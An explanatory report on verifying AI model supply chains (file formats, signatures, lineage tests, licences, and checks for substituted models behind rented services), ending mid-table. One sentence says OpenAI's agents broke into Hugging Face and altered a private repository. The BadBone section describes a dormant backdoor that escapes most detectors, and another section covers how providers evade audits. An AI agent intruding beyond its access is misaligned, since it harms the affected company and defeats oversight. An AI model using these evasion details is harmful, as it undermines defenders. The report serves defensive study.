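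The receiver still has to check that the file is in the safer format. A file's extension is also a label, and Qin and colleagues found it unreliable. Of 1,266 unscanned files with extensions that suggested Pickle, 580 did not need Pickle to load. Those mistakes were harmless, but mistaking a Pickle file for a safer one would be harmful. A program should therefore use a loader that accepts only safetensors, not one that chooses a loading method to suit the file.

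Safetensors covers only the weights. A repository can also contain Python code that a model needs in order to run, and that code can do anything an ordinary program can. The format also doesn't restrict what the model has learned, since a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers like the rest.

### What a signature on a model covers

A model usually comes as a set of files. The weights may take up several, and others hold its settings and the vocabulary it uses to split up text. Changing any of them can change how the model behaves. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a signing scheme that covers the whole set:

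1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, either with its own key or through Sigstore, the service behind the signatures on TanStack's packages.
4. The receiver computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.

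Unlike a commit hash, a valid signature shows who approved the files. It also remains valid when another catalogue distributes the same files, so a Vertex AI customer could check that a model's files are the ones its original publisher signed, without trusting the platform's copy.

In a name takeover, the attacker can sign the malicious files with their own key, and the signature will be valid. If the receiver's program looks up the expected key on the publisher's Hugging Face page, it will find the attacker's key, because the attacker now controls the page. The receiver needs to have recorded the publisher's key earlier or to get it from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website. The program must also refuse unsigned files, or the attacker can leave the signature out. Refusing unsigned files is practical only if the publishers the company depends on sign their models.

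Signatures also help if someone breaks into the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models after an intrusion in July 2026. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI later reported that they had changed one private source-code repository at Hugging Face but that the change never reached a release. A receiver with a publisher's signature, or a hash from before the intrusion, could confirm that a particular model was intact without relying on either company.

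Converting a model changes its hashes, so whoever converts it has to sign the new files, and receivers then have to trust that party as well. If the conversion is one of the repeatable steps that Cesarano and Monperrus would check by hash, a receiver who has the signed original can repeat it and compare the results.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger base model, and it works properly only with the exact version its developers trained it on. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no standard dependency file records this requirement and no installer enforces it. A signed adapter and a signed base model can therefore both pass their checks even if the adapter was trained on a different version of the model.

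### Why nobody can rebuild the weights

Training gives different weights each time, so rebuilding a model cannot expose tampering as it would have for the TanStack packages. Receivers have to rely on whoever attests to the training run. Nobody can reconstruct the history of a training run afterwards, so its record matters more than the log of a software build, which a developer can replace by running the build again. If the publisher left a dataset out of the record, repeating the listed steps would not reliably reveal the omission.

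Cesarano and Monperrus discuss two ways to check the training itself. The first is to measure how much honest runs normally differ and check whether a new run falls within that range. A full rerun would cost about as much as the original training, and a backdoor that rarely affects the model's output might still fall within the normal range. The second is to train inside secure hardware that signs a statement of what it ran. This would make it harder to lie about the procedure, but training that follows the stated procedure can still use poisoned data. Neither method yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

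### A backdoor that most tests missed

The remaining check is to test the finished model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into three image-recognition models and tried six published defences against them. The backdoor works only if the victim has adapted the model to a new task by prompt learning and the image contains the attacker's trigger, a small white square. Prompt learning here means adding a learned border of pixels to every image while leaving the model's weights unchanged.

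When both conditions held, the backdoored version of ResNet50, a standard image model, put 98.66% of images with the trigger into the class the attacker had chosen. Without the learned border, the backdoored models put 0.10% of images with the trigger into that class, the same as clean models, and their overall error rates also matched. A receiver who tested the downloaded model would therefore have seen nothing unusual, even if they had the trigger.

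Yang and colleagues made two backdoored versions of each model, one that assigns images to a chosen class and one that only causes errors. They ran three detectors and one removal method, NAD, on all six versions. They ran two other removal methods on a single version of a smaller model, ResNet18.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Passed all six as clean, with scores of at most 1.45 against an alarm threshold of 2 |
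| ABS | Detection | Passed all six as clean |
| MNTD | Detection by a panel of 50 classifiers | At least 98% of the panel flagged the two versions of BiT; at most 40% flagged any of the four ResNets |
| NAD | Removal | Attack on ResNet50 still succeeded 99.10% of the time |
| CLP | Removal | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Removal | Backdoor survived, and accuracy fell to 13.94% |

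The detectors raised an alarm in two of 18 tests, counting MNTD as raising one only when a majority of its panel flagged the model. Even those two alarms are hard to interpret, because the MNTD results cover only backdoored models and don't show how often the panel would have flagged a clean BiT model.

CLP may have done better than Yang and colleagues suggest. They count it as a failure because the model lost accuracy, but a clean ResNet18 scored only 54.10% on the same task in their other experiments. The backdoored model had scored higher because the attacker had trained it on similar images. Most of the accuracy lost to CLP may therefore have come from that extra training, leaving a model about as accurate as a clean one.

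Yang and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure to the backdoor's dormancy. Most defences test for a reaction to the trigger alone, and this backdoor also needs the learned border. Dormancy explains why the downloaded model looks clean, but it is only part of the reason the detectors failed. When Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models that already had the border, the detectors still missed most of the backdoors. Scanning again after the user adapts the model is therefore not a reliable remedy, though Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* could suggest that it is, because it describes the clean results as covering the period before adaptation.

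Help Net Security reports no known case of the attack in a deployed system, and the tests of the defences used only image models adapted to one small set of photographs. To go unnoticed, the attacker needs a fair idea of the victim's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with pictures of faces and the victim's task was to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 11.5%, so close to guessing among ten classes that any user would notice.

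A more careful user might also have noticed that the backdoored ResNet50 scored 72.03% on its original task, against 76.15% for the clean model. If the supplier had presented it as the standard ResNet50, comparing its hash with the official file's would have exposed the change without a backdoor detector. But if the supplier had published it as a new model of its own, the user would have had no official file or earlier score to compare it with, and the supplier's signature would have been valid.

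## What a model's page says about its ancestry and licence

A buyer with no official file to compare a model against can still read the model's page. On Hugging Face, a publisher can list the model's licence, its training datasets and its base model (the existing model it was built from). Publishers supply these entries themselves, and many leave them blank. Developers who build on the model copy the entries to their own pages or replace them, so an error can spread through a long chain of later models.

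A licence is valid because the owner grants it, like the payment token in the accounts assistant. However, a model's publisher can grant only the rights it has, and some rights may belong to the people who made the training data. A model's ancestry is a matter of fact, and outsiders can often check what the publisher says about it because the weights keep traces of the base model.

### Licences from dataset to application

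The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is part of 1,656 applications on GitHub. Its page lists 21 training datasets and gives the model's licence as Apache-2.0, which allows almost any use. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) looked up the datasets' licences and found restrictions that the model's licence doesn't show. Nine datasets have no licence, which by default leaves all rights with their creators. Three have share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts the work to release the result on the same terms.

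Jewitt and colleagues call this licence laundering. To measure how common it is, they traced licences along chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. They used each model's page to link it to its datasets, and searched GitHub for code that loads the model. They identified each application's licence with ScanCode, a licence-detection program. They left out models that no application called directly, then dropped 32,161 chains containing a licence they could not classify. That left 232,270 chains, made up of 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

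Popular items count many times in these figures. A dataset behind ten models, each used by 100 applications, accounts for 1,000 chains.

The items carried 765 different licence names, and the researchers could match 270 of them to recognised licences. They grouped licences by the obligations each imposes, using the five categories in the table, plus one for public-domain works and one called "unknown" for empty fields and vague entries such as "other".

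| Category | Examples | Typical condition | Chains in which it survives from dataset to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence notice | 95.1% |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA, LGPL | Release adaptations on the same terms | 4.7% |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Publish the source of derived programs under the same licence | Under 7% |
| Machine-learning licences | OpenRAIL, Llama | Avoid listed uses, such as surveillance | Under 7% |
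| Restrictive Creative Commons | Non-commercial, no-derivatives | No commercial use, or no adaptations | Under 7% |

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Users further down the chain usually can't see the gap, because when the dataset had no licence, the model had one in 88.8% of cases. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of training images, declares no licence, yet 208 of the 243 models trained on it do, and these models are used in 1,709 applications. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its data lacked, so clarifying the status of those datasets would help many users.

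Even among the 87,639 chains with a licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one licence category. Most of the losses happened between dataset and model. Of these chains, 23.9% lost a category only at that step, 5.5% only between model and application, and 8.1% at both steps. A company that compares only the model's licence with the application's would miss most of these losses.

Copyleft terms are lost most often between dataset and model, and machine-learning licence terms between model and application. Copyleft is kept from dataset to model in only 0.9% of cases, but from model to application in 39.0%, perhaps because application developers have long experience with it and tools that look for it. Machine-learning licences are kept from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases and from model to application in 4.2%. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a machine-learning licence, and 314 of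 the 321 applications that use it and declare a licence don't carry its terms forward.

Developers may be choosing permissive licences whatever lies upstream, so the 95.1% for permissive licences may not show that they pass these on faithfully. When a dataset was copyleft, 93.1% of the transitions to a model also ended at a permissive label. If copyleft data are the "bad" case in the odds formula from the start of this report, b is about 0.93 and g is about 0.95. The ratio is close to one, so a permissive label is almost no help in judging whether a model was trained on copyleft data. The comparison is rough, because the 95.1% covers both steps and the 93.1% only the first.

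### Lost labels and lost rights

Jewitt and colleagues tracked labels, which don't settle anyone's legal position. An application that downloads StarCoder when it runs may contain none of StarCoder's weights, and the application's licence may then correctly describe its own code. StarCoder's terms are still on StarCoder's page, but the application's users may never go there. A dataset's share-alike terms may not bind a model at all if training the model was fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held that training a model on books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not.

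The same case shows that the risk is real. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Jewitt and colleagues connect the case with Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. The dataset circulated under an MIT licence that nobody with rights in the books had granted. A careful developer who traced a model back to Books3 would have found a permissive label at the source and might have stopped there. Tracing can't reveal that the first label was false, even though it can reveal terms that somebody dropped along the way.

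The study covers only popular models among the 7.1% on Hugging Face that declare their training data. Publishers who disclose their data may be more careful about licences than the rest. Some of the "other" entries counted as unknown may also be deliberate choices of an unusual licence, which would make the 62.3% figure too high.

The Data Provenance Initiative had earlier audited the licences of widely used training datasets and documented missing and ambiguous entries, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). Jewitt and colleagues add an account of what happens to such entries afterwards.

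Programs already trace software packages' licences through their dependencies and warn about conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues found no program that does this from a Hugging Face dataset to a GitHub application, so somebody has to do it by hand. At an assumed ten minutes per dataset, checking MiniLM's 21 would take three and a half hours. If one person published the result, the developers of all 1,656 applications could use it instead of each repeating the work. The check can't begin for the 93% of models without a declared dataset, and Jewitt and colleagues advise developers to count the missing list as a risk in itself.

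### Reading ancestry from the weights

The base-model field is just as patchy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. A missing or false entry can hide a restrictive licence. It can also hide a known flaw, since a user who doesn't know a model's parent won't know that a warning about the parent applies to them.

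Several disputes have concerned undeclared parent models. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project had copied much of its model from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A year later, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), compared the spread of the weights in each layer of the two models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the layer-by-layer patterns had a correlation of 0.927, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the accusation, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat the calculation. The method's developers acknowledge that it works better on larger models.

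A model's weights can reveal its ancestry because training starts from random numbers. Models trained separately start from different numbers and end up with almost unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a new purpose, changes the weights only slightly. A simple test therefore treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and measures the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with its original and found a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

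A similarity score still needs a threshold, and Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to set one without guessing. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small parts that each compute one number. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's order, so the 17th unit in one still resembles the 17th in the other. The orders in separately trained models are unrelated.

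The test uses this as follows. It measures how similar the first model is to the second, then shuffles the first model's hidden units T times and measures again each time. Leaving ties aside, the result is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the original order has no advantage over a shuffled one, and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.01 then gives a false alarm for 1% of independent pairs, provided the first model's training treated all hidden units alike. The test requires no assumption about the second model, so a developer can test a suspected copy without trusting its publisher.

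With 99 shuffles, p can't go below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also used a faster version, which matches each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether the matches follow the original order. They ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama design. In the faster version, all 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third as many as its ancestor, Llama 2, was trained on. The related pairs' p-values were so far below the rest that a receiver could set the threshold at one in a million and still find all of them.

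A copier can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose another test, which compares two sets of weights that a copier would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. This test also separated all the related pairs from the 141 independent ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. However, its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, and a copier may find a disguise that nobody has tried.

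Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool, modelDNA, for routine use. It downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes on a laptop. In a trial on 15 real models, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. These are the developers' own results, and the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%.

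The tool can also examine merges, models that someone made by averaging the weights of several others. If x₁, x₂ and so on are samples of the parents' weights and y is the matching sample from the merged model, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

where the α's are the parents' shares and add up to one. The tool finds the shares that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. A publisher who named only one of several parents could be found out this way, as long as the others were among the candidates.

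### Cisco's test and its errors

The network-equipment company Cisco released a free tool of this kind, the *Model Provenance Kit*, in April 2026. It first compares the two models' configuration files, which describe their design. If these are inconclusive, it compares the weights in five ways. Two use the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word. A third uses the normalisation layers, small sets of weights that keep the numbers inside the model within a workable range. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings and normalisation layers very little. The fourth compares the overall size of the weights in each layer, and the fifth compares the weights themselves. The tool combines the five results into a score between 0 and 1.

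Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that, with a threshold of 0.70, the kit classified 96.4% of them correctly, with a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. That works out to 52 of the 55 related pairs found and one of the 56 unrelated pairs wrongly matched.

Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. This would explain why the kit missed three relatives. The explanation doesn't identify the unrelated pair that the kit matched, which is the more serious mistake by Cisco's own standard. In its definition of provenance, published for use with the kit, Cisco argues that reviewers should call doubtful pairs independent because a false match can lead directly to an accusation of theft,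 while other checks may catch a missed match.

The accuracy figure is probably too high for new models. Cisco says in its documentation that it used a 111-pair benchmark to weight the kit's five comparisons. If the published results come from the same benchmark, as the matching size suggests, the kit was tested on the pairs used to set its weights. At a rate of one false match in 56, comparing a model with all of the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's database would produce two or three false matches. The real number should be lower, since Cisco chose difficult pairs for the benchmark and the search skips models of very different size.

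If the configuration files match closely enough in the first stage, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the score from the weights. Yet Cisco explains that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently, and its definition of provenance excludes models that merely share a design. The uploader can also edit the configuration file. A user who gets a "Confirmed Match" should therefore check the separate weight score before drawing any conclusion.

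### What a match cannot establish

One form of distillation is to train a new model on an existing model's answers, which can copy much of what the existing model does without copying its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to tests on weights, and Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it started from its own random weights. Cisco's definition counts formal distillation as descent, so its tool is meant to detect a relationship that the weights may not contain.

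*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example in its study of the Nemotron models published by the US chipmaker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some of them started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own models. NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. They did this once with Cisco's weight score and once with the company VAIL's test of model behaviour.

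| Documented source of the weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of Qwen in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Models that started from NVIDIA's own weights are no closer to Qwen in their weights than the average would suggest, but they are closer in their behaviour. Training on text written by Qwen could explain this. Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco and VAIL, say they can't rule out other causes, including differences between the two catalogues. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Measured by weights, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models that started from Qwen and for those that started from NVIDIA's own weights, so a buyer could not use it to tell which group a single model belongs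 to.

Tests that compare models' answers can also mislead about descent. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but in Zhu and colleagues' study its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than two unrelated models' outputs did. More careful methods add a comparison group. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) includes control models, and reports a parent only if a candidate resembles the tested model more than every control does, by a statistically significant margin. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a list of likely ancestors, long enough to include all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. Both methods work only if someone has included the real parent among the candidates.

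A match between two models doesn't show which came first, because similarity is symmetric. Establishing the order requires release dates and documents. A match also doesn't show wrongdoing. NVIDIA's use of Qwen is public, and a developer may have a licence or a private agreement. A match gives a buyer worried about an inherited backdoor a reason to test for one, though later training may have removed it.

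The tests also depend on the labels they are meant to check, because researchers mostly use publishers' documentation to determine which pairs of models in a benchmark are related. This is reasonable when large laboratories describe their own model families, but it means the published error rates come mainly from cases in which nobody was hiding a model's ancestry.

### Bills of materials for AI

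Instead of testing a finished model, one can ask its publisher for a better record. Software companies already use bills of materials, which list everything that went into a product, to find out which of their programs contain a vulnerable package. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can include datasets and models. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues argue in *TAIBOM* (2025) that these formats don't firmly connect a model to the data and code that produced it, and that model cards contain only the publisher's own description.

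The proposed Trusted AI Bill of Materials gives each dataset, training program, settings file and set of weights its own signed record with a hash. The record for the weights refers to the records for the data and code, and the record for the running system refers to the weights. A receiver can follow these references back and confirm that every file is the one the publisher recorded. If someone later discovers a flaw in a dataset or training library, users can find out which models it affected.

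Unlike an entry on a model's page, such a record is authentic and bound to exact files, but it can still be false. Safronov and colleagues say the scheme assumes that dataset providers and signers are trustworthy. They also present it as a way to detect poisoned training data, but the hash will still match if someone poisoned the data before the publisher recorded its hash.

Licences have the same weakness. Jewitt and colleagues point out that nothing fills in AI bills of materials automatically, so publishers would probably start from the entries they already have. A publisher who believed the MIT label on Books3 would have signed a record repeating it.

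Safronov and colleagues don't report measurements of the scheme's overhead. They warn that hashing and signing very large datasets could be impractical, and suggest covering only a sample of the data, which takes less work but makes tampering easier to miss. If the publisher hashes a random 1% of the blocks in a dataset and an attacker who doesn't know which ones alters 100 blocks, the chance of detecting the change is about 63%. If the attacker alters only one block, the chance is 1%. The scheme has no procedure yet for withdrawing a record after someone finds that a component was compromised, and they leave this to future work.

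### Proofs of training

A publisher could go further and prove that a particular training run produced the model. Akgül and colleagues describe a system for doing this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a computation was correct which doesn't reveal the private data in it. It covers fine-tuning that adds a small adapter to a public base model, and works like this:

1. The publisher lists the training data with their sources and licences, and commits to the list with a hash.
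2. The training program chooses the data for each step by a rule that others can check.
3. For each step, the publisher's computer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights, the chosen data and the declared settings.
4. It combines these proofs into a single one, which the receiver checks against the base model, the committed list and the finished adapter.

This works only if the arithmetic is exact, so the system replaces the usual floating-point calculations with simpler fixed-point ones. That avoids the rounding differences of ordinary training but makes the model 2 to 3% worse at predicting text on the standard measure.

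The publisher does almost all of the work. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds of computing to prove each step, so proving 1,000 steps one after another would take roughly five to nine hours. The receiver downloads a file of 4 to 6 megabytes and checks it in less than a fifth of a second. These figures need independent confirmation because they come from a preprint that also includes long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. They also give little indication of how much computing it would take to prove how a large base model was trained, which is a far bigger computation.

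If the system works as described, a receiver would not have to take the publisher's word for which base model an adapter uses or which records it was trained on. The receiver would still have to rely on trust or on tests of the weights to establish the base model's own ancestry. The same applies to the origin of the training text, because the proof does not distinguish sentences written by people from sentences generated by another company's model. The publisher also enters the licences in the committed list, and the proof would be valid even if they were wrong.

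## The name of the model behind a rented service

The company can't use hashes or ancestry tests to check the larger, rented model that the accounts department's assistant uses, because the provider keeps the weights. The only identification the company gets is the model name that the provider's software puts in each reply. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of ways to check rented models, classes such names as claims rather than attestations because they come with no cryptographic evidence of what ran.

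Companies often pay a provider to run models that anyone can download, because large models need more hardware than most companies want to buy.

### Why the name may be wrong

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe several ways the model a provider runs can differ from the one it names. The provider may answer with a smaller model from the same family and charge for the larger one. It may run a quantised version to save memory. When demand is high, it may send some requests to another version with spare capacity, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. In each case, the customer's program still receives fluent text in the expected format.

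A request can also pass through a gateway, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out that the customer can't see which model the gateway picks, what settings it applies or how it calculates the bill. They tested ten commercial gateways and report silent substitutions, lost conversation history and charges that differed from the published prices. One of their tests was a 25-turn conversation in which the user stated a preference, changed it midway and asked for it at the end. They also tracked the number of cached tokens, pieces of text that the service has already processed, because the cache starts again when the model changes. But the gateway reports that number itself, so it could falsify it to hide a switch.

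### An audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting how they get that access, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell. The researchers began with papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, that had published their code. Of 92 projects that called language models over the internet, 21 used at least one of these resellers. The researchers then searched GitHub for those resellers' web addresses, found more projects and resellers, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They identified 17 resellers, used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the resellers.

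The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all, between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the customer had paid for. In three more, the name matched, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official service.

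| Closest match | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small open model from another family | 4 | GPT-5 matched to GLM-4-9B |
| Version without extended reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched to DeepSeek-Chat |
| Different release in the same line | 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash matched to Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Larger model from the same developer | 2 | GPT-5-mini matched to GPT-5 |

Saving money would explain the first two rows, but a reseller gains nothing by answering a request for GPT-5-mini with GPT-5. Some of these matches may be LLMmap's mistakes. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the claimed model and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 endpoints on average. But the trial covered only three claimed models, which the researchers served themselves, and a reseller's hidden instructions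 or unusual settings could raise the error rate.

The largest benchmark gap was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers, a difference of up to 47.21 percentage points. Yet LLMmap identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

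The results for GPT-5 show the opposite pattern. The two endpoints that LLMmap matched to GLM-4-9B scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers also tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which got 3.33% of the same problems right. GLM-4-9B is therefore unlikely to have written the resellers' answers. LLMmap can only name models in its database, so the endpoints seem more likely to have run a strong model missing from the database, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

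Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the model but doesn't prove it or show what the reseller intended. A pass means only that the tests found no substitution during the period they covered. The researchers don't extend their findings to the other 14 resellers. They claim to have refuted the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate link between price and accuracy.

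Substitution affects researchers as well as customers. In one test of whether Gemini 2.5 Flash would assist with harmful requests, the official service scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale, and the resellers scored about 0.67. A safety study run through one of these resellers would have made the official model look safer than it was.

### Asking the model, and studying its style

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several models such questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they answered direct questions about size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the answer with a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the customer's message. When the researchers told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, they mostly claimed to be LLaMA,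 though a few replies contradicted the instruction. Lin and colleagues left the question out of their audit for this reason.

A classifier, a program trained to recognise each model's writing style, is more accurate when the models are very different. In earlier work, classifiers told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate four models from their own 8-bit quantised versions, using 10,000 training samples per version. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, which is about chance. A provider can therefore serve a quantised version without this check detecting it.

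Benchmark scores barely distinguish a quantised model from the original. Qwen2-72B scored 82.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised version scored 81.99%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. If the provider doesn't disclose its temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are, a customer can't tell whether a low score comes from that setting or from a different model.

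### Comparing distributions of replies

A more sensitive check is to ask the same question many times and compare the range of replies with the range from a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues tested a version of this called model equality testing. It uses a measure of distance between two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent replies from the trusted copy P, y and y′ are independent replies from the service Q, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions where two replies have the same token. The result is zero if replies from P and Q are as similar to each other as replies from the same source.

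Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour" and every reply is a single token. The trusted copy returns "blue" all eight times, and the service returns "blue" twice and "red" six times. If we treat these shares as probabilities, two replies from the trusted copy always match, two from the service match with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and one from each match with probability 0.25. So MMD² = 1 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.125.

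A permutation test shows whether chance could produce a distance this large. The auditor randomly divides the 16 replies into two groups of eight and computes the distance again. If the source made no difference, the original grouping should look like any other. Of the 12,870 possible divisions, only the 90 that put all six "red" replies in one group give a distance as large as 1.125. The p-value is therefore 90/12,870, or 0.7%, and an auditor using the usual 5% threshold would flag the service. With half as many replies in the same proportions, the p-value would be 14%, too high for the auditor to flag it.

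A provider can weaken the test by substituting only some of the time. If a share s of requests goes to the other model, MMD² is multiplied by s². In the example, sending 20% of requests to the substitute reduces the expected distance from 1.125 to 0.045. Cai and colleagues found that when quantised versions supplied 20% of the replies, the test's power (its chance of detecting a real substitution) fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the power was usually close to 5% even when all the replies came from the quantised version.

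The test can also flag honest providers. In 100 queries with randomness turned off, no commercial service's output exactly matched what the researchers got from the same models on their own machines. Differences in hardware and software are enough to change the text.

### Token probabilities and changes over time

Some services also return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token. An auditor with the weights can run the same text through a trusted copy and compare the probabilities. Cai and colleagues call this the strongest software check, because even quantisation shifts the probabilities, but differences in hardware and software shift them too. A provider can easily block the check by not returning the probabilities, and in March 2025 Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius AI didn't return them. A provider that does return them could switch to the genuine model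 whenever it recognises an audit.

Users can now cheaply monitor a service on a regular basis if it returns token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request one token at a time and compare the average probabilities over time. They report that this can detect a single step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely reply. A small change in the model breaks the tie and noticeably shifts the replies.

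Both methods detect that a service has changed since the last visit, so a provider that has served the wrong model from the start would pass. But for a customer who tested the assistant thoroughly before using it, a change matters most, because it makes those test results out of date.

### Tests for providers that try to hide

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of dishonest provider. An oblivious provider substitutes models regardless of who is asking. A filtering provider recognises published audit questions and sends them to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to reproduce the genuine model's pattern of answers to any short question.

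Auditors can make filtering harder by using questions that look like ordinary traffic, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes. Partial substitution has also become easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that, when a substitute answered 30% of requests, detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures apply to pairs of models that differed enough to qualify.

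Harmless differences between honest providers are still a problem. They choose their own temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repetition, and rarely publish them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, recalibrated the MMD test and the rank-based test to tolerate these choices, and found that neither could then detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Their own method works on the idea that a provider's settings affect all its replies, while a substitute produces a few that stand out. It gives each reply a score:

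z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For the token at position t, sₜ measures how surprising the token is under the claimed model, Hₜ is the average surprise expected if the claimed model had written it, and σₜ² is the variance. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, which accounts for the effect of most settings. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven in 200.

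The table gives the chance of detection when one of several models answered 10% of 200 requests for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
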